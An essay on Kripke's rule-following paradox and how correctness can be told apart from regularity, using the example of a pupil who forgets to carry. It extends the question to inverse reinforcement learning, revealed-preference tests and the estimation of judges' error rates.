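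Kripke concedes that the quus hypothesis is wild, but he lets Jones cite any fact about her past behaviour or her mind to refute it, and he assumes that she knows all of those facts perfectly. Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, infers that the argument concerns the constitutive question rather than the limits of our knowledge. If someone who knew everything about Jones still could not find what made it true that she meant plus, then nothing made it true. This is the usual reading, though Hannah Ginsborg and some others think that doubts about knowledge play an essential part in the argument.

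### The man who forgets to carry

Jones's obvious reply is that if anyone had asked her for 68 + 57 last year, she would have answered 125. That is a fact about her dispositions, which cover questions nobody has asked her. On the simple dispositional theory, to mean addition by "+" is to be disposed to answer such questions with the sum.

This deals with quus as first defined, since Jones was never disposed to answer 5. Kripke's sceptic then redefines quus so that it differs from addition only for numbers too large for her to have any disposition to add, such as those that would take longer than her lifetime to read. The British philosopher Simon Blackburn replied that a glass on Earth is also disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay on the way there. Similarly, Jones's present dispositions might extend to numbers she will never reach. Boghossian was sympathetic to such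 replies in 1989, but by 2015 he thought the comparison failed. The glass could be on Alpha Centauri and still be the same sort of glass, whereas Jones might need a brain the size of the universe to handle the numbers. She would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess with such a brain, but nobody concludes from this that she has the potential to be world champion.

A more direct difficulty arises with small numbers. Smith, in the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, regularly forgets to carry. Asked for 19 + 19, he adds 9 and 9 to get 18, writes down 8, forgets the 1, adds 1 and 1, and answers 28. For two-digit numbers with tens digits $a$ and $c$ and units digits $b$ and $d$, his answers follow a formula:

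$$s(10a + b,\; 10c + d) = 10(a + c) + \big((b + d) \bmod 10\big)$$

Here "mod 10" means keeping only the last digit. For 68 + 57, the formula gives 110 + 5 = 115. Of the 100 possible pairs of units digits, 55 require no carrying, so Smith gives the correct sum for those and an answer 10 too low for the other 45.

Most people would say that Smith means addition and is bad at it. On the simple theory, however, what he means depends on the answers he is disposed to give. Those answers fit $s$, so by "+" he means $s$, and $s(19, 19)$ is 28. He has therefore made no mistake, and he never will as long as he keeps forgetting to carry. On this theory, a teacher who shows him how to carry is persuading him to use the sign for a different function, not correcting him.

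Boghossian gives the example of a speaker who, on a sufficiently dark night, is disposed to apply the word "horse" to a cow that looks like a horse. If the word means whatever he is disposed to apply it to, then it means "horse or cow", and he is right to apply it to the cow. The dispositional theory has replaced "whatever he does is right" with "whatever he would do is right". It adds many hypothetical acts to the record of his behaviour, but gives no way to tell which of them are correct.

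### Whether the argument needs meaning to be normative

Kripke wrote that the relation of meaning to future action is "normative, not descriptive", and philosophers have argued ever since about whether meaning is normative. Many who deny that it is are defending naturalistic theories of meaning. If the argument about Smith depended on the claim that meaning is normative, it would beg the question against them.

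In *The Argument from Normativity against Dispositional Analyses of Meaning*, Guardo separates several claims that are often called "the normativity of meaning". The weakest is that a sentence has a meaning only if its utterances can be divided, at least roughly and in principle, into correct and incorrect ones. Guardo notes that even the philosopher Fred Dretske, who opposed the normativity of meaning, practically says this. Guardo defends a much stronger claim, that whatever determines correct use must also be able to motivate the speaker.

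Smith's case requires only the weak claim. The simple theory goes wrong because it counts 28 as a correct answer, whether or not Smith is obliged to give correct ones. (An actor who calls a pantomime cow a horse has applied the word to something that isn't a horse, but he has probably done nothing he ought not to.) The Stanford Encyclopedia accordingly treats the error problem as a failure to get a word's extension right, meaning the set of things to which it correctly applies, and lists the normativity problem separately. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy places systematic errors under the normative aspect of meaning, and Boghossian speaks of "objections from normativity". But Boghossian uses "normativity" to mean only that words have conditions of correct use, so this difference is mostly one of terminology.

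Recent work also separates these issues. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, which she edited, describes Henry Jackman as answering the objection about mistakes separately from the objection about justification. Another contributor, Daniel Whiting, explains what it would mean for meaning to be normative but does not try to show that it is. It would mean that norms of truth apply to assertions because of what the words mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* distinguishes norms that give words their meaning from norms that words have because of their meaning. One can reject both kinds and still think that 28 is the wrong answer to 19 + 19.

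Even if someone found a set of dispositions that matched addition exactly, Kripke would object that they show only what a person would answer, not what she should answer. Boghossian doubts that this objection can be settled before anyone has proposed a particular set of dispositions.

### Smith at his best

A defender of dispositions can say that only some of them determine meaning. If Smith forgets to carry because he is tired, for example, what he means might depend instead on how he would answer at his best. According to Boghossian, the defender must then identify a property that a disposition has if and only if it is a disposition to use the word correctly, and must describe this property without mentioning meaning or correctness. Otherwise the theory assumes the standard it was supposed to explain.

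Kripke thought that attempts to specify ideal conditions would fail in one of two ways. If the theorist describes the conditions in physical terms, by imagining that Jones has extra brain matter and a very long life, nobody knows what she would say. She might go insane. If the theorist instead imagines that she can carry out her intentions about "+", he assumes that she already intends one function rather than another.

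Boghossian argues that ideal conditions are no easier to specify for ordinary perception. Neil sees a currawong, an Australian bird, and judges that it is a magpie. He could make this mistake sober and in perfect light because he believes that magpies look like that, that only magpies live nearby, or that the Pope is always right and has called this bird a magpie. Indefinitely many sets of background beliefs could lead him to the same mistake, and ideal conditions would have to exclude them all. The natural way to do so is to stipulate that Neil has no false beliefs about what magpies look like, where they live, or whose word to trust. But this stipulation identifies his beliefs by their content, and the theory was meant to explain how thoughts come to have content.

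Smith could be in Neil's position. He may be rested and attentive and still leave out the 1 because he believes that carrying is only for sums with three or more numbers. Boghossian offers his argument as a sketch, and it doesn't rule out that someone will find a suitable description, but the existing proposals have trouble with cases like this. Dretske took the ideal conditions to be those in which a person first learned the word. If Smith was ill on the day his class learned to carry, his mistake originated in those conditions.

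Jared Warren's dispositional theory, published in 2020, allows for error even under the conditions it uses to define meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the theory holds that Jones means addition if she is stably disposed to answer with the sum in the overwhelming majority of normal situations. A situation is normal if nothing is interfering with her general cognitive functioning, so she is not drunk, exhausted or badly hungover, and there are no mind-altering chemicals in the air. Her disposition is stable if the ratio of other answers to sums tends towards zero as she answers more questions. This improves on the simple theory because Warren can call it a mistake when Jones gets a sum wrong after a party, or occasionally on an ordinary morning.

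The encyclopedia objects that Jones could have this disposition and mean some other function, in which case all her sums would be wrong answers. To exclude this, it argues, Warren would have to add that in normal situations she means addition. Warren could fairly reply that the objection assumes his theory is false. If meaning addition is the same thing as having the disposition, nobody can have it and mean something else. But his definition still doesn't imply that Smith is mistaken. The theory can explain lapses, but Smith forgets to carry even when he is perfectly clear-headed. If all pairs of units digits come up equally often, his ratio of other answers to sums stays near 45 to 55 however many problems he does, and his disposition to answer with $s$ is the stable one.

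Jackman's reply handles Smith's case better. He thinks Kripke was wrong to tie the meaning of each word to a particular disposition. On his view, what someone means depends on all their dispositions together, just as an interpreter would have to work out a stranger's language and beliefs from everything the stranger said and did. Suppose Smith is puzzled when he counts two heaps of 19 marbles and gets 38, or would not accept 28 pounds as payment for two debts of 19 pounds. An interpreter would conclude that he means addition but uses a faulty method on paper. His written sums are then mistakes by a standard that depends on his other dispositions and not on those sums.

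However, the approach needs a reason to give the marbles more weight than the paper. Interpreters usually prefer the reading on which a speaker is mostly right and reasonable, and this requires their own view of what is right. The approach also finds no mistake in a man whose counting, shopping and arithmetic all agree with $s$, though perhaps he would not be making one.

### A hidden disposition, and what it is for

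Some philosophers take a disposition to be a real state of a person or thing. *Solving Kripke/Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Paradox* (2002), a City University of New York doctoral dissertation that draws on work by C. B. Martin and John Heil, argues that this state is responsible for its manifestations and so is distinct from them. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, although it does not break when dropped. Similarly, Smith might have a real disposition to add that does not show because he is inattentive at the second column. Psychologists and linguists make a related distinction between competence and performance.

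This allows a gap between what Smith does and the rule he follows. But an observer needs some way to tell a hidden disposition to add from a plain disposition to compute $s$. The dissertation treats this as a matter for scientific hypotheses, and there could certainly be evidence. If Smith carries correctly whenever he works on squared paper, that suggests he can add and that something interferes when he works without it.

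Kripke's remarks about calculating machines show that such evidence leaves open whether something is malfunctioning. If a loose wire makes a machine drop every carry, an engineer calls it broken. Considered purely as a physical object, however, the machine behaves as any machine with that wiring would. It malfunctions only in relation to what its designer intended. Similarly, a complete account of Smith's brain might identify the state that makes him leave out the 1, but it would not establish whether that state is a fault in an adding mechanism or part of some other mechanism.

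Natural selection might take the place of the designer. The philosopher Ruth Millikan developed this idea in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). Hearts exist today because our ancestors' hearts pumped blood, so pumping blood is what a heart is for. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has that function but fails to perform it. Something can also have a function that it rarely performs. Very few sperm fertilise an egg, but fertilising eggs is still what sperm are for.

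Millikan's account leaves more room for individuals to be mistaken than any other attempt to derive a standard from natural facts. Its standard depends on how ancestors behaved and why that behaviour helped them to survive and reproduce, not on anything the individual does or would do, so almost every living member of a kind could fall short of it. Natural selection did not shape anyone's use of the plus sign, but the account covers learned behaviour indirectly, by deriving the purposes of that behaviour from the functions of the mechanisms with which we learn.

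A history of selection is also a finite record, however, so one can still ask which function was selected for. Frogs snap at small dark things that move, and for most of their history nearly all of these were flies. The snapping may have been selected for catching flies or for catching small dark moving things, and a frog that swallows a lead pellet has made a mistake only on the first description. Jerry Fodor raised this objection to biological theories of meaning. Millikan answers that a function must explain why the ancestors succeeded. This works well against quus-like alternatives, because their clauses about untried cases explain nothing about past success. It is less decisive for the frog, since "it caught flies" and "it caught small dark things, which were flies" are both reasonable explanations of how its ancestors got fed.

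Proper functioning does not guarantee true judgments either. Neil's eyes and brain may be working as natural selection shaped them to when he mistakes the currawong for a magpie because someone told him it was one. This is a serious problem for theories that use biology to define conditions in which people cannot err. Boghossian leaves open whether Millikan's theory is one of these.

### Agreement with other speakers

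Unlike his classmates, Smith does not carry. Under the solution Kripke offered on Wittgenstein's behalf, no fact about Smith makes it true that he means addition. People are still entitled to say that he does if his answers agree with theirs often enough, especially in simple cases, and if his wrong answers look like slips in the same procedure. By that test, 115 for 68 + 57 might pass as a slip, but 5 would not.

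Crispin Wright went further in a 1980 book, holding that only a community's agreement makes an individual's answers correct or incorrect, though he later seems to have changed his mind. He wrote that "for the community itself there is no authority, so no standard to meet". On this view, Smith is wrong because everyone else answers 38, and 28 would be right if everyone forgot to carry.

Boghossian objects that people tend to make the same mistakes. If a cow on a dark night can fool him, it can fool 17,000 others with eyes like his. The community is therefore disposed to call such cows "horses", so on Wright's view "horse" means "horse or horsey-looking cow on a dark night". A communitarian could accept this and say that agreement is the best substitute for truth we can have. Boghossian grants that agreement resembles truth in some ways, since we have some reason to accept a judgment that others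 reach independently. But almost every word would then mean something other than we think. The communitarian also can't count only the judgments people make in daylight. That would require separating better dispositions from worse, and anyone who could do that for a community could do it for a single person without considering the others.

Boghossian also argues that we do not treat agreement as basic. Suppose I judge whether Jones means addition by comparing her answers with mine. If I learn that I was drunk when I worked out my answers, I will stop using them as a test. I want her to agree with me only when I have been reliable at giving sums, so ultimately I want her to give sums.

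*A Kripkensteinian Dispositionalism* instead denies that any criteria of correctness govern the use of words. It holds that communication works because people's dispositions agree or, for someone living alone, because that person's dispositions are stable. This view is at least consistent, but it gives up the distinction between a norm and a regularity. When Smith answers differently from his classmates, his teacher can report the difference but has no basis for marking him wrong.

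### Brandom's two arguments

In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Robert Brandom gave two general arguments against reducing correctness to facts about conduct, one about regularities and the other about sanctions.

Suppose that an act is correct if it continues the regularity in what someone has done so far. Brandom objects that there is no such thing as *the* regularity. Any finite set of acts fits many regularities, which agree about everything done so far and disagree about what comes next. Take a pupil who has written 2, 4, 6, 8, 10. The numbers fit the rule "add 2", but they also fit the following formula for the $n$th number, whatever value we choose for $c$:

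$$f(n) = 2n + c\,\frac{(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)(n-4)(n-5)}{120}$$

For each of the first five numbers one of the brackets is zero, so the formula gives 2, 4, 6, 8, 10. The sixth number is $12 + c$. If $c$ is 0 the pupil should write 12, if $c$ is 1 she should write 13, and for any other number there is a value of $c$ that makes it the regular continuation. So whatever she writes next will conform to some regularities in her past conduct and break others. We can call it irregular only after we have decided which regularity matters, and her conduct does not determine which one does.

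One might choose the simplest hypothesis about what someone means. David Lewis thought that adding is more natural than quadding, since quadding involves doing something different when the numbers get big. James Shaw, in the anniversary volume, similarly argues that Jones meant addition because it is the most regular continuation of the "core, good applications" that she and other calculators have made. Everyone uses simplicity to guess what people mean, and it is an excellent guide, but it is less clear that simplicity can make it true that they mean it. Kripke and Wright pointed out that Jones doesn't find out what she means by looking for the simplest hypothesis about her past answers. Simplicity is also less useful against $s$ than against quus, because adding the columns and ignoring the carry is a uniform procedure, simpler in one way than addition. To exclude it, Shaw needs to leave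 Smith's uncarried sums out of the good applications, which requires a prior judgment about which applications are good.

Brandom's second argument is against the theory that an act is incorrect if and only if others penalise it. Hart similarly took criticism of deviations to be one mark of a social rule. Suppose a teacher puts a cross against Smith's answer of 28 and, because she is in a hurry, also against a neighbour's correct answer of 38. She then overlooks another pupil's 28. The teacher has made two mistakes, but the theory cannot count them as mistakes, because it implies that the 38 is wrong and the unmarked 28 is right.

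The natural repair is to call an answer incorrect if it *deserves* a cross, or if it would be correct to put one there. This uses the notion of correctness again, now applied to the teacher. If her marking is correct because an inspector would approve of it, the same question arises for the inspector, and then for whoever oversees the inspector. If it is correct because it fits the regular pattern of her marking, the first argument applies. A finite pile of marked books fits "cross out whatever is not the sum" and "cross out whatever is not the quum" equally well if the numbers are small.

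Brandom still gives sanctions a role. He thinks norms arise from people treating one another as committed or entitled to do things, but that nobody can describe this fully without normative words. When a court takes away a dangerous driver's licence, for example, the penalty is itself a change in what the driver is permitted to do. Critics doubt that even such norms are enough to fix what words mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia argues that a pattern of noises people ought or ought not to make may still fit more than one interpretation.

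Ginsborg similarly stops short of a full reduction. She holds that to mean something by a word is to be disposed to use it in certain ways and to regard those uses as appropriate, and that a person can do this without already grasping a rule. On her account, correct uses are those that a person is disposed to regard as appropriate. But Smith regards his 28 as entirely appropriate. Unless Ginsborg can discount that reaction, her account again implies that whatever seems right to him is right.

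### Meaning as a basic fact

Non-reductionists think it is a mistake to try to explain meaning in terms of something more basic. They say that Smith means addition, and that no description of him that leaves out meaning and understanding will explain what that consists in. On their view, his answer is wrong simply because he means addition and 28 is not the sum. Boghossian ends up sympathetic to a view of this kind, though he applies it to the contents of thoughts rather than directly to words.

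Kripke had considered this answer and called it desperate. He objected that meaning addition would have to be a finite state of a finite mind and yet settle the right answer to infinitely many questions. Jones would also have to know without observation that she was in this state. Boghossian replies that this shows only that such states are puzzling. He argues that the discussion began from the fact that thoughts have consequences for endlessly many cases, and that Kripke gives no independent reason to think this impossible.

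It is harder to explain how the state guides anyone, and on this question Boghossian also criticises the view. If Jones has to infer what the rule for addition requires for 68 + 57, she must follow a rule of inference. To apply that rule she would need another inference, and so on. Alexander Miller answers that a person with the right training applies a rule with no further step between accepting it and using it. That stops the regress, but the training is in following rules, which Miller does not try to explain in other terms. Verheggen thinks non-reductionists can still say something informative. She argues that nobody can have standards of correctness without being aware that she might be mistaken, and that this awareness requires communicating with another person about a world they share.

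Anandi Hattiangadi concludes from Kripke's argument that there could be exact physical duplicates of us who mean quaddition by "+". If she is right, even all the physical facts, including every disposition, would not determine whether an answer was a mistake. Many philosophers will take this as a reason to reconsider the reductive theories, since it is hard to see what else could distinguish us from our duplicates.

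But even on Hattiangadi's view, behaviour can be evidence of what people mean. Smith's teacher can easily see that he has made a mistake. She knows that he is in an arithmetic class, that he learned "+" from people who use it for addition, and that he looks embarrassed when she gets out the marbles. None of this would convince Kripke's sceptic, who would reinterpret the marbles and the embarrassment too. The teacher can mark the answer wrong because she already takes Smith to be adding.

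## Inferring what an agent aims at from its choices

Economists and computer scientists, unlike Smith's teacher, often have to infer a person's aims from the person's choices. An aim is a standard that some choices fail to meet. A woman who wants to get home as fast as possible makes a mistake by her own standard if she takes the slower of two roads. But an observer who has only a list of the roads she took must infer her aim from the same choices he wants to judge by it.

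Computer scientists call one version of this problem inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer gives a machine a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the machine learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. This works well for chess, where a win can count as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. A reward function for scrambling an egg is much harder to write down. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer the function from the behaviour of someone who can already do the task.

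Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They assumed that the observed conduct was optimal, so on their approach none of it can be a mistake. Even under this assumption, a large set of reward functions fits any given policy (a rule for what to do in each situation), a problem they called degeneracy. The simplest example is a reward of zero for everything, which makes all conduct optimal. Ng and Russell suggested choosing a reward that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from worse ones, but only as a heuristic.

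Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Suppose that a reward function gives the woman 5 extra points when she reaches a bridge and takes them away when she leaves it. She will choose the same roads as before. In general, one can attach any number $\Phi(s)$ to each situation $s$ and change the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$ as follows, where $\gamma$ is the rate at which the agent discounts future rewards:

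$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

This change, called potential shaping, never affects which policies are best. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) that ambiguity matters only if the rewards that fit the data give different answers for what the observer wants to compute. An observer who wants to know which roads were mistakes can ignore the bridge points, but has to exclude the reward of zero, under which no road could be a mistake.

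### Nine choices in ten

People are not perfect at getting what they want, so most later methods assume that they choose the better option more often than the worse one. A common assumption is the logistic choice rule. Let $d$ be the value of option A minus the value of option B, and let $\beta$ be the agent's consistency. The probability of choosing A is then

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta d}}$$

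If $\beta$ is zero, the agent may as well toss a coin. If $\beta$ is large, the agent nearly always takes the better option.

Suppose an agent picks A in 900 trials out of 1,000. Rearranging the rule gives

$$\beta d = \ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} = \ln 9 \approx 2.2$$

The choices therefore determine the product of consistency and strength of preference, but not either one separately. The agent may have a consistency of 1 and a preference of 2.2, or a consistency of 22 and a preference of 0.1. In both cases A is better and the 100 choices of B were errors, although they were much worse for the agent in the first case.

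The product is also 2.2 if both numbers are negative. With $\beta = -1$ and $d = -2.2$, the agent prefers B but tends to choose the worse option, so the 900 choices of A were the errors. For example, if A is accepting a cigarette and B is refusing one, a smoker who badly wants to give up might still accept nine times in ten.

There may also have been no errors. Suppose the agent likes variety, and chooses the share $p$ of trials in which to pick A so as to maximise

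$$p\,d + \frac{1}{\beta}\Big[-p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)\Big]$$

The expression in square brackets is the entropy of the choices, which is largest when the agent picks A and B equally often. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta d$, which is the logistic rule again. With $\beta d = \ln 9$, the best share of A is 90%, and the 100 choices of B are part of what the agent wants.

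Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that machine learning and econometrics arrived at this rule in different ways. Machine-learning researchers added an entropy term to the reward, as above. Econometricians assumed that people always choose the best option but respond to circumstances the observer cannot see. On this assumption, someone who drinks coffee on nine mornings out of ten may have tea whenever she has a sore throat, and again she makes no errors.

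A million more trials would not help to choose between these readings, because they would only measure the 90% more precisely.

The difficulty increases if people choose more consistently between some pairs of options than others. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) studies this possibility because developers train language models on people's judgments of which of two answers is better. People may split evenly between two answers because the answers are about equally good, or because one has a serious flaw that few readers notice. Suppose three options have true values A = 2, B = 1 and C = 0. People choose A over B 60% of the time and A over C 60% of the time, but B over C 88% of the time, because the difference between B and C is easy to see. The majority is right about every pair. But a standard model that assumes the same consistency for all pairs ranks B above A, because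 B beats C by a much larger margin than A does. An observer who trusted this ranking would conclude that the 60% who chose A over B were mistaken, when it was the 40% who chose B.

Response times can supply some information that choices lack. Xing analysed an earlier experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. People took an average of 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. So a slow answer suggests a close comparison, whereas a single choice carried almost no information about the size of the difference. However, a quick answer doesn't show whether the person chose the better option or the worse one. The experimenters could count errors in this task because they had set the angles.

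### Separating the planner from the reward

The sign reversal in the 90% example does not depend on the logistic rule. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into conduct. The planner includes all of the person's biases, forgetfulness and skill. A pair fits a policy $\pi$ if

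$$p(R) = \pi$$

The observer is assumed to know the person's whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. The observer can therefore predict everything the person will do and has nothing more to learn by watching. Kripke's sceptic about plus and quus makes the same concession.

Even with this knowledge, the observer cannot rule out any reward function, because for any $R$, a planner that ignores its input and always produces $\pi$ fits the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a no-free-lunch result, after theorems showing that no learning method succeeds without assumptions about its subject. If a machine is supposed to help someone on the basis of her behaviour, then whatever policy it follows, some reward function that fits her behaviour makes that policy at least half as bad as the worst it could have followed.

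Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, as scientists usually do, doesn't work for choosing among the pairs of planner and reward that fit an agent's policy. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A program that produces a fitting pair can also produce the policy, with a short extra instruction to apply the planner to the reward, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.

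But some absurd pairs are hardly more complex than the policy, because a short program can construct them from it. One combines a reward of zero with the planner that ignores its input. Another combines a perfect planner with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. On both descriptions, the person never makes a mistake. Reversing the signs in the second pair gives a person who always does what he least wants, so every act is a mistake.

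Favouring simpler explanations also fails to rule out the opposite of the correct answer. If we start with the planner and reward function that best describe a person's real biases and aims, then reverse the reward and instruct the planner to reverse it back, the new pair produces the same behaviour and the program is only slightly longer.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the correct pair is considerably more complex than the absurd ones, though the arguments for this are weaker. They point out that a correct pair would have to specify each bias exactly. In one experiment, for example, people offered different amounts for goods depending on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgments about what is rational also differ between cultures, and even between occasions for the same person. These are good reasons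 to expect complexity, but they do not prove it. Even if the conjecture is false, the correct pair is only about as simple as the absurd ones, so a preference for simplicity still doesn't select it.

The argument depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language that gives the correct pair a very short name, but they would already need to know which pair is correct.

In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Only one possible hand would beat hers, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls. Perhaps she wants his money and has worked out that he is unlikely to have that hand. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him, and has taken his confidence as a sign that he will win. If Bob then shows a weaker hand, her call succeeded on the first reading, but on the second she misjudged him and failed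 to get what she wanted.

If Alice were a computer program, one could read her code to see whether she calculates probabilities from the cards or estimates Bob's hand from his manner. So the theorem does not rule out that her aim consists in something about her other than her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that reading the code helps only if labels such as "probability of winning" mean what they appear to mean. If Alice were human, one would have to say what her brain states represent, which is the problem that dispositional theories of meaning faced.

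In practice, people often agree when they judge each other's aims and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about which aims are likely and what counts as roughly rational conduct. They call these normative assumptions and hold that nobody could derive them from observation alone.

### Testing for consistency

Economists have a method that seems to avoid these assumptions. They test whether a shopper's purchases could serve any stable set of wants, without guessing what those wants are. According to the theory of revealed preference, which goes back to Paul Samuelson's work in the 1930s, a shopper who buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another likes her own basket at least as much. If the other basket was cheaper, she must like her own more, because otherwise she would have bought the cheaper one and spent the difference on something extra.

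Suppose that in the first week apples cost £2 and pears £1, and a shopper buys 4 apples and 2 pears for £10. In the second week apples cost £1 and pears £2, and she buys 2 apples and 4 pears, again for £10. Each week the other basket would have cost £8, so her first choice implies that she prefers the first basket, and her second implies that she prefers the second. This violates the generalised axiom of revealed preference, which forbids such a cycle.

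The economist Sydney Afriat proposed an index of how serious a violation is, now called the critical cost efficiency index. A basket counts as turned down only if it would have cost less than a share $e$ of what the shopper spent. The index is the largest $e$ at which the contradiction disappears. Here the contradiction remains as long as $8 < 10e$, so the index is 0.8. A consistent shopper scores 1.

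The test finds a conflict between the two weeks, but it doesn't show which week's choice was a mistake. Neither was, if her tastes changed or she needed pears for a tart. Economists also disagree about what the index measures. Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability*, interpret it as inefficiency, meaning that the shopper spends more than she needs to for a given level of satisfaction. Dziewulski (2018), in *Just-noticeable difference as a behavioural foundation of the critical cost-efficiency index*, shows that the index is equivalent to a kind of just-noticeable difference, so a low score may mean that she can't tell similar baskets apart, not that she is wasting money.

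Echenique (2021), in *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, doubts that the index measures wasted income. He also shows that a person with less stable preferences can get the better score. Murphy and Banerjee (2025) point out in *A caveat for the application of the critical cost efficiency index* that even a score of 1 does not guarantee consistency. Suppose, in the shopping example, that apples and pears had both cost £1 in the first week, so that both baskets cost £6. Choosing the first would show that she liked it at least as much as the second, which her later purchase would still contradict. But any $e$ below 1 would remove the contradiction, so the index would be 1.

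A consistent shopper may also be wrong every time. An agent who wants B and always picks A passes every consistency test.

Amartya Sen (1993) makes a more basic objection in *Internal Consistency of Choice*. He argues that nobody can determine whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. Suppose a dinner guest politely takes nothing rather than the last apple in a bowl. When the bowl also holds a second apple, she takes the one she left before. Adding the second apple has changed her choice between the first apple and nothing, which violates the usual conditions of consistency. But both choices follow her rule against taking the last apple.

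In Sen's other well-known example, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would go home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. The guest learns something about the host from the offer of cocaine, so it is sensible for her to change her view of having tea there.

A defender of consistency tests can describe the options more finely. "Taking the last apple" and "taking one apple and leaving another" are different acts, and under those descriptions the dinner guest is consistent. This reply is fair, but it raises a problem like that of grouping red lights at the junction, because the observer needs to know the rule of politeness to see that the number of apples matters. If he could split options whenever he liked, he could describe every choice as unique, and nobody would ever be inconsistent. A consistency test detects a violation of a stated axiom under a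 stated description of the options. The observer must justify both the axiom and the description before calling the violation an error.

### Assumptions that make aims identifiable

An observer who assumes enough can identify a good deal. In the 90% example, the most natural assumption is that $\beta$ is positive, so that the agent tends to choose what it prefers. If the observer also assumes that hidden circumstances never made B better and that the agent has no taste for variety, he can conclude that A is better and the error rate is 10%. This is sensible for most everyday choices, but it assumes that people mostly succeed in choosing what they prefer, which is wrong for the smoker.

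If the logistic rule is extended to sequences of choices, and the observer knows the consequences of each action and how the agent discounts the future, little ambiguity about the reward remains. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out a theorem, proved by Magnac and Thesmar in 2002, that any two rewards producing the same choice probabilities differ only by potential shaping. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) selects one reward from each such family by adding a normalisation, such as setting the reward of one action to zero. This is a convention and adds no information about the agent. The same paper shows that the logarithm of the choice probabilities is itself a reward that fits. In the 90% example, this gives A a reward of $\ln 0.9$ and B a reward of $\ln 0.1$, which differ by $\ln 9$, as the logistic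 rule requires. This reward only restates how often the agent chose each option, and the observer can read those frequencies as preferences only by assuming the logistic rule.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that watching the agent in several environments can reduce the ambiguity further. A potential that cancels out when actions have one set of consequences may not cancel out when they have another. This method requires the observer to assume that the agent wants the same things in each environment. It also doesn't reduce the ambiguity about the planner. An agent that reliably does the opposite of what it wants will do so in every environment, and Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows what the agent would do in all situations.

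The inference therefore depends on the behavioural model, the assumed relation between what people want and what they do. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, think that no realistic model will be completely accurate, since a full account would answer many of the main questions of psychology and cognitive science. For example, most models assume that people discount the future at a constant rate, but psychologists have found that people give extra weight to the immediate present. Someone may prefer £110 in 31 days to £100 in 30 days, but take £100 today over £110 tomorrow. A researcher can build this pattern into a better model and predict the choices well, but better predictions don't settle whether the impatience is part of what the person wants or a fault in how he pursues it.

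Inferred preferences can be useful even if they aren't people's real ones. Rawat and Rust describe a system that inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and used them to improve its route recommendations by 16–24% on a measure of route quality. Skalse and Abate observe that someone who only wants a machine to imitate people well need not care whether the inferred preferences are real. But the difference matters to anyone who wants to know which travellers made a mistake.

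Observers can also use the order in which people make their choices. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider someone who is still finding out what she likes, such as a film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. They first assume only that her average loss, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero. An observer can then do well at identifying the best option by guessing that it is whatever she chose last. But they prove that he cannot reliably learn how much better it is than the others. To recover the value of every option, they assume that she follows the logistic rule, that her estimates approach the true values, and that the observer knows her $\beta$ and the sum of the values.

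These assumptions let an observer identify her early choices as mistakes, because her later choices provide an independent standard. Her behaviour supplies that standard, but not the assumption that she improves with time. The assumption is reasonable for films. But if a man drank moderately at thirty and drinks heavily at fifty, an observer who assumed he had been learning what was good for him would count the moderate years as the mistake.

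## Estimating error rates from disagreement between judges

If one radiologist says that an arm is broken and another says that it isn't, at least one of them is wrong, even if we don't know which. If they disagree about 26 X-rays in 100, they have made at least 26 errors between them. A single agent's choices, by contrast, don't guarantee that it has made any errors. Statisticians have also used disagreements to estimate how often each judge is wrong, without an answer key. This is the strongest formal argument that behaviour alone can reveal error.

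Latent-class models treat the true answer to each question as an unobserved variable. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed the best-known version in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, for patient records in which different observers may record the same fact differently. *Evaluating Classifiers Without Expert Labels* (2012) sets out the calculation. It starts with provisional answers, such as the majority's, and uses them to estimate how often each judge gives each response when a given answer is true. These rates are used to decide how much weight to give each judge, which produces better provisional answers. The two steps are repeated until the estimates stop changing.

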